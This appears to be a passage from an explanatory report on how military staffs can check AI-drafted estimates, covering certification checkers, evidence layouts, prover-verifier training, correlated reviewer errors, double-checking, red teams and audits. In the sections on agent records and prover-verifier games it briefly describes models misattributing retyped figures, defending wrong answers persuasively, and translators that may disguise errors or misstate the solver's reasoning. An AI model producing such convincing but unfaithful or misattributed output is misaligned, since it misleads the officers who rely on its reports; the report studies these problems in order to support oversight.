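3. It repeats the scoring with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the claim only if the real number scores well and beats all of them.

This strict checker certified 85 claims, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. But it certified only about a third of the traceable claims, after the researchers corrected for deliberately oversampling certified claims. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the evidence shown to the human labelers, accepted about 95% of the traceable claims. It also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable claims (36%), while the strict checker accepted 7. Among the claims the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

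A staff with such a checker could trust most of what it certified, but would have to treat everything else as unchecked rather than wrong, because between 57% and 72% of the uncertified claims were traceable. The checker certified 23% of claims in the sample set aside for the final test. At that rate, an officer with 100 figures would have 77 left to trace.

How an agent keeps its records may matter more than the checker. The strict checker certified an average of 76% of the claims from one OpenAI agent, but only 8% to 17% from each of seven others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers directly from the result files instead of having the model retype them, which they think would have prevented most of the misattribution. A drafting tool could likewise copy the figure 2,563 straight from its spreadsheet cell. This evidence comes from one set of scientific problems, though, and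 supply figures may be easier or harder to trace.

### Whether a clearer layout helps readers

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the structured form. A model tagged the facts, formulas, calculations and variables in solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers presented the solutions in four ways to 125 university students. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error.

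| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Colored text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

The time differences could be due to chance. The gain in identifying the faulty step is better evidence than the first column of results, where a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment can't show whether the displays also led students to reject good work. The plain text came from the same tagged content as the other displays, so tagging alone did not produce the gain. Readers benefited from how the displays presented that content, such as by giving each quantity a consistent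 color and keeping the problem in view.

A newer experiment suggests the opposite. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare six formats. When a solution contained an error, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time in ordinary step-by-step text, but only 57.1% when the solution began with a plan and then carried it out. They also wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct planned solutions, compared with 7.7% of the plain ones. People seem to have trusted the tidy, planned format more than they should have. It was the most popular of the six, and they said they would rely on it almost as much as on the plain text (3.88 against 4.04 out of 5).

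These percentages probably rest on only 20 to 26 judgments each, so the ranking could change in a larger study. Splitting each problem into smaller questions exposed the faulty step nearly as well as plain text did, at 90.5%, but produced the most false alarms. One possible reason for the conflict with Zhou and colleagues is that their displays helped readers follow each quantity, while a plan adds text that readers have to match with the working. If so, a staff should use structure to label its inputs and leave out any description of the method that the reviewer doesn't need.

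### Trust without different behavior

Even a useful layout may not change what busy people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that breaks a model's answer and its source documents into separate claims and matches them. It shows which claims in the answer lack support and which relevant claims in the documents the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used it to edit an AI-written draft of about 300 words on Mars missions, and edited another draft with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to their sources.

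| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, where 1 means an unedited draft | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they didn't edit its draft any more than they did without it. Over half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer each new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Others found the screen cluttered.

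The reliance score counts changed words, so replacing one badly wrong number would hardly have moved it. PaperTrail may therefore have helped people catch mistakes that the score didn't capture. Still, the result is a warning for a staff with a deadline, because officers need time to act on their doubts even when structured evidence makes that easier.

### Training models to write solutions that others can check

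Developers can also train models to write in a way that others can check. In one method, a model writes solutions and a weaker model judges them. Sometimes the writer must defend a wrong answer, which teaches the judge to resist persuasive mistakes. According to Zhu and colleagues, when Kirchner and colleagues used this method in 2024, the improvement in checking carried over to humans, but the writer became less accurate. On school mathematics, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

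Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, called a translator, rewrites the solution without changing its answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a model trained with a version of the older method was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method may have scored lower partly because its model had no chance to reason before writing.

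The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but the researchers didn't test whether people could check them more easily. They also used small models that are now years old. More than two in five answers were still wrong, and the translator was meant to keep the solver's answer. To discourage it from disguising errors, the researchers penalized convincing solutions with wrong answers during training.

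A translated solution may also be unfaithful to the solver's reasoning, since the translator writes it after the solver has chosen the answer. In a judgment about the enemy, the translation might only make weak reasoning easier to read.

### A division's orders and doctrine in one system

On a larger scale, the Army has tried organizing planning documents for a model. In *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Thad Weist describes a two-week exercise at the Command and General Staff College, where he teaches. Sixty-one students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, and an AI system played the corps headquarters above them.

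The faculty used the Army's Vantage data platform to build two ontologies, which are databases that sort information into defined types and record how the items relate. One held the division's material, from receipt of its mission through its running estimates and rehearsal products. The other held intelligence and operations summaries from previous years. The faculty also converted manuals on operations, planning and Chinese tactics into structured entries that the model could use.

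The system then produced updates on the enemy, damage reports and new tasks for the students. When the faculty had a neighboring division fall 12 hours behind, the AI generated two new intelligence questions about a possible gap between the units. By the third day, after the faculty fed its own summaries back into it, the AI was projecting enemy movements five days ahead.

Weist writes that the team validated the model's ability to refer to the manuals. This test is useful, but a model can cite the right manual and still apply it wrongly. The article gives no error count for the AI's products and no comparison with a human corps staff. Many of the events, including a mass migration behind the division's lines, were invented for training, so there were often no real facts to check the AI's products against.

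The faculty had structured the model's inputs, but the article doesn't describe any links from statements in the model's products back to those inputs. Intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages now averaged 20. If each page took equally long to check, a 20-page summary would take almost seven times as long as a three-page one. The officer running the corps cell was a medical service officer with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection, so was poorly placed to notice mistakes in those fields. Weist warns that such exercises may produce long but shallow products and lead officers to accept them uncritically.

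Feeding summaries back into the system would be more dangerous in a real operation, because a guess in Monday's summary could appear as a sourced fact in Tuesday's estimate. To prevent this, the source column should name the original report and never an earlier AI draft.

### Where structure does not help

Company B's estimate could follow all four rules and still be wrong. If the battalion copied yesterday's stock into this morning's status report, the spreadsheet will correctly subtract 2,563 from an outdated number. Solatorio warns that readers may take a verified mark as proof that the whole answer is right, when it means only that a number matches a record.

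The estimate may also test the wrong assumption. It gives exact limits for the hours of movement, which could draw a reviewer's attention to that assumption. Suppose the battalion also expects the same tankers to supply Company C, which needs 1,000 gallons. The battalion is then 563 gallons short, or 330 without Company B's reserve, even if the Bradleys move for exactly 8 hours. No row mentions Company C, so a reviewer could approve every row without discovering the shortage.

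A standard list of required rows would catch some omissions. If every fuel estimate had to include a row for other units that draw on the same stock, a blank would prompt a question. But a model might invent an entry to fill the row, so the form should allow "unknown" as an answer. PaperTrail's list of omitted claims is another partial remedy, but it covers only the documents the system has. The list can also be incomplete, because PaperTrail's claim-extraction method recovered only 62% and 88% of the claims on a reference list in two tests.

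The savings also differ between the layers of an estimate. This assessment is inferred from the checks described in earlier sections.

| Layer | What structure saves | What stays as hard as before |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, rates and deadlines | Searching for the source | Finding out whether the source is right |
| Arithmetic | Nearly all the work | Deciding whether the formula fits the task |
| Running hours and ammunition use | Working out what the draft assumed | Predicting how hard the fighting will be |
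| Routes and ground | Identifying the route and the date of the data | Inspecting the ground, or ruling out every alternative |
| Enemy location and readiness | Seeing how old the reports are and whether they share a source | Getting access to secret evidence, or finding new evidence |
| Enemy intent | Separating the reports from the conclusion | Knowing what the enemy will do |

Careful wording doesn't fill these gaps. Zhu and colleagues found that matching a justification's language to the model's confidence didn't help the AI readers in their study tell right answers from wrong ones.

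## Dividing the checking among staff sections and independent cells

The structured fuel estimate discussed above listed the operations or intelligence section beside each entry that the supply section could not settle alone. A staff can do the same with all its drafts, sending each claim to whoever can check it most easily.

### Who should check what

Suppose a supply officer can confirm a fuel rate in 2 minutes but needs an hour to find out whether a forest track will carry loaded trucks after rain. A terrain specialist with the soil data can check the track in 5 minutes but needs 15 to find the right fuel table. Checking both claims would take the supply officer 62 minutes, but the work takes 7 minutes in total if each person checks the claim they know about. Both may lack the clearance to check an enemy location that rests on a secret report.

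Dividing the checking also makes more checks worth doing. Under Lijo's formula, a search that is too slow to justify for one officer can be well worth doing for another who finds errors faster.

In their Modern War Institute article, the Fort Polk captains tell brigades to appoint "named validators by product class" before they adopt AI. They also want a single authoritative copy of each product and a way to track versions, because the tools redraft tables whenever the plan changes. An officer's approval of the noon fuel table doesn't cover the three o'clock version. The captains credit their section chiefs but don't otherwise say who validated which product in their own brigade. The list below is an inference from the checks each product needs.

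| Product | Named validator | What the validator needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks taken from the division's order | Plans officer | Nothing but the order |
| Fuel estimate | Supply section | Running hours from operations, type of ground from the terrain team |
| Route and march time | Terrain team | Closures from scouts, likely ambush sites from intelligence |
| Enemy location and strength | Intelligence section | Sightings from the battalions |
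| Synchronization matrix | Operations section | Each section's confirmation of its own rows |

Naming a person may also narrow the gap between an error's consequences for the drafter and its consequences for the force, because the commander knows whom to ask about the error.

Some staffs put this division of work into the prompt. DVIDS (2026), the military's media service, carries a sample prompt for a corps staff that has to judge which plan the enemy is following. In the prompt, the intelligence section leads the assessment and the operations section only provides context. That may shape the draft, but the officers also need to know which of them must check it.

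### Claims that fall between sections

Errors are most likely to slip through in the last column of the table. Suppose a model estimates fuel for the company of 14 Bradleys at 12 gallons an hour, an invented rate for firm ground, but the route crosses rugged ground, where the published rate is 18. The draft then gives about 1,658 gallons for the same day's movement as before, instead of 2,330.

The supply section confirms that 12 is the correct rate for firm ground. The terrain team confirms that its overlay shows rugged ground along the route. Both have done their jobs, but the company is still 672 gallons short because nobody compared the two answers. To prevent this, the staff can make the supply officer responsible for the whole figure, including the questions that only the terrain team can answer.

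### The Marine Corps exercises

Officers may use AI most for the work they are least able to check. The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year and gave a small number of students a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students used it more when they worked outside their own specialty. One Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when his role in the exercise was supply or information planner.

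His reason was that he expected the model to be more reliable on the basics of an unfamiliar field than on the advanced parts of his own, and he may have been right. But a supply specialist would have been more likely to notice a wrong planning factor. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields. They saw little need for the model, and when they consulted it, they often found that its answers repeated what they already knew.

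Chapa, a faculty member, and Cantu, a graduate, base this on surveys and the vendor's usage records. They give no usage figures or error counts, so their account shows where students turned to the model but not how much harm this did. The obvious remedy is to have a logistician check the artillery officer's draft, but the small teams in the earlier exercises couldn't always do this, and a headquarters that has lost people may not be able to either.

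### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether they miss the same errors as the first. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the usual arithmetic for reviewers who each find 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, two reviewers both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, and a third would reduce this to 2.7%. But if the second reviewer relies on the same source in the same way as the first, they miss the same errors, and 30% still get through.

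Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim, and it works equally well for two officers. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Errors that both miss |
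|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 30% |

The formula also shows that a reviewer who differs from the first isn't always better than a more accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models in pairs. When they used one method to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. For the two reviewers above, the same drop in correlation would help about as much as replacing the second reviewer with someone who misses 25% of errors instead of 30%.

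### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Two officers who check a draft with AI may be using models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

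Forecasts are closer to an enemy estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. If the errors are of similar size, averaging the forecasts of three such models reduces the expected squared error by only about 15%, compared with about 53% for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2. A staff that gets the same answer about the enemy's reserve from three chatbots therefore has much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

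Contradictions reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models each agree that the northern road is shorter and also that the southern road is shorter, they share an error that a checker can detect without a map. But this test misses the error when the models consistently favor the wrong road.

A shared database has the same effect as a shared model. Two officers who check a draft against the same outdated fuel report will both approve the old figure, so a phone call to the unit would be a better second check than another reader. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, found something similar with computer code. A panel of AI judges was right about whether code worked in 82.4% of cases, while running tests on the code gave the right verdict in 87.6%. When test results replaced one judge's vote only in cases where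 the panel was split by one vote, the panel's accuracy rose to 85.6%, and only 16% of the decisions required tests.

A reviewer who sees the first reviewer's verdict can also copy an error from it. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people checked a document that a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this didn't happen when the colleague was less reliable.

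Cymek's own results are more reassuring. In two experiments, people searched blurred images for a rare letter. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than expected from two independent searchers. In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. When the marks stopped appearing, the second inspectors still found about as many targets as people working alone. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

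### Whether a second check weakens the first

A first reviewer may also relax because someone else will look. The best evidence comes from a 2026 trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, in which 82 nurses at two children's hospitals gave simulated medications that contained planted errors. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked separately found 77.7%. Pairs would have found about 89% if their two checks had been fully independent and each as careful as a lone nurse's.

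Only experienced nurses benefited from double-checking, which raised their detection rate from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs did no better than individuals. These nurses found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two. Double-checking also took about five extra minutes for each set of medications.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses on real wards skip second checks when they are busy or can't find a colleague. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. A lieutenant checking a major's estimate might hesitate too. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation, covering 40 months and 4,417 children, in which dropping mandatory double checks for high-risk medications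 did not increase errors. Nurses check numbers against documents under time pressure, which is closer to staff work than searching images for letters.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much time a second review saves. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes and the first reviewer finds 70% of errors. An equally good, fully independent second reviewer saves about 21 minutes per draft. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the saving is about 10 minutes. If their misses are independent but the first reviewer relaxes and finds only 56% of errors, the saving is about 17 minutes. A half-hour second review isn't worthwhile in any of these cases, but it is in all of them if a missed error wastes 10,000 minutes. This supports the advice of Zhao and colleagues to reserve independent checks for higher-risk situations.

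### Reviewers who spoil correct work

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers never damage a correct draft. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows how misleading that assumption can be. Two AI models had each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Each then reviewed the answers of a third model, which had answered 786 of the same questions correctly.

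| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 786 |
| Haiku-4-5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The reviewer that corrected more errors made the work worse overall. Its score on the questions could not have predicted this, because the other reviewer had the same score.

Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how many of the draft's answers are wrong. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 43% of the wrong answers but changed 8% of the right ones to wrong. At those rates, its review improves a set of answers only if more than about 16% of them are wrong. For Haiku-4-5, the threshold is about 25%. A reviewer who helps now could therefore introduce more errors than they correct once the drafting model improves.

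The experiment involved no people, and Bui and Mai used questions chosen partly because models disagreed about them, so it isn't evidence that officers spoil correct work at similar rates. An officer who changes a fuel rate after reading the table is unlikely to make it worse. The danger is greater when the reviewer has only an opinion, as with enemy intent. The experiment does suggest that a staff should choose validators by how well they review drafts rather than how well they write their own estimates, and should count the correct lines they change as well as the errors they catch. The staff could also require validators to cite a source for each change.

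### Red teams and independent cells

An independent cell checks a product it had no part in making, ideally using different sources. A military red team similarly looks for weak assumptions in its own side's plan, whereas a wargame tests the plan against the enemy's likely moves. A wargame can therefore miss a bad assumption, such as counting on an ally who won't fight.

*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes the red team at US Central Command, on which Gerber served. In 2013, the command based its plans on the assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for adding them to the plans, and nobody had to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power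 until December 2024.

A former member chose those two cases, so they don't show how often red teams are right, but they suggest that finding a weak assumption isn't enough. Gerber wants planners to present the red team's findings to the commander and record why they rejected any of them.

Few people can do this work. The Army's red-team school closed in 2021, and Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, found only 235 red-team positions listed across the active Army, National Guard and Reserve in September 2024. Oren wants trained members in divisions, brigades and battalions, serving as an extra duty. They would join the planning from the start, which Oren acknowledges may take longer. They could challenge an assumption in the first hour, but they would be less independent than an outside cell because they would share the staff's drafts and sources.

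AI could make independent checking harder to arrange if it leads to smaller staffs. In a Command and General Staff College experiment that Small Wars Journal described in April 2026, two students with AI agents worked on the same mission analysis as a staff of 14. On a staff of two, both people help make the draft, so nobody is left to check it independently.

### Light review or random deep audits

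A staff with few officers to spare can check every brief lightly or a few thoroughly. Light checking catches more errors for the same effort, at least at first. Lijo's AI reviewer caught a third of the planted errors with a single lookup, because it picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance. If nine briefs each contain an error and the staff has time for nine lookups, one lookup per brief should catch three errors, while a full audit of one brief will use all nine lookups and catch one error.

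Light review depends on the reviewer noticing that something looks wrong, so it reveals little about well-hidden errors. Random deep audits can measure how common those errors are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking that people still understand research done by AI, calculates that if 25% of products fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same formula, reaching that chance takes 44 audits if 10% fail and 152 if 3% fail. A brigade writes too few orders for this, so it would have to audit individual claims or pool its results with other brigades. Auditing 17 claims from one order would be less informative than auditing 17 from different orders, because one bad source can affect all the claims in an order.

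The audits should include claims on which reviewers agree. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods gave the same figure in 43 reports, and 35 of those figures were wrong. Rechecking only the five disagreements would have shown that the methods were equally accurate, but not that each was right in only eight of the 48 reports.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes using the AI's confidence scores, rather than random selection, to choose which decisions an expert reviews. The method adjusts the confidence threshold over time so that no more than a chosen share of errors goes undetected. This guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but it assumes that the auditor is always right and that every audit takes the same effort. Those assumptions are reasonable for checking fuel arithmetic but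 unrealistic when the estimate concerns enemy intent.

A staff could have its named validators look at every draft and an outside cell fully audit a few randomly chosen claims each week. Many of those audits would finish too late to correct the order before it went out. But they would show each section chief how often a given kind of error gets past the section, which would help the chief decide how long to check the next draft.
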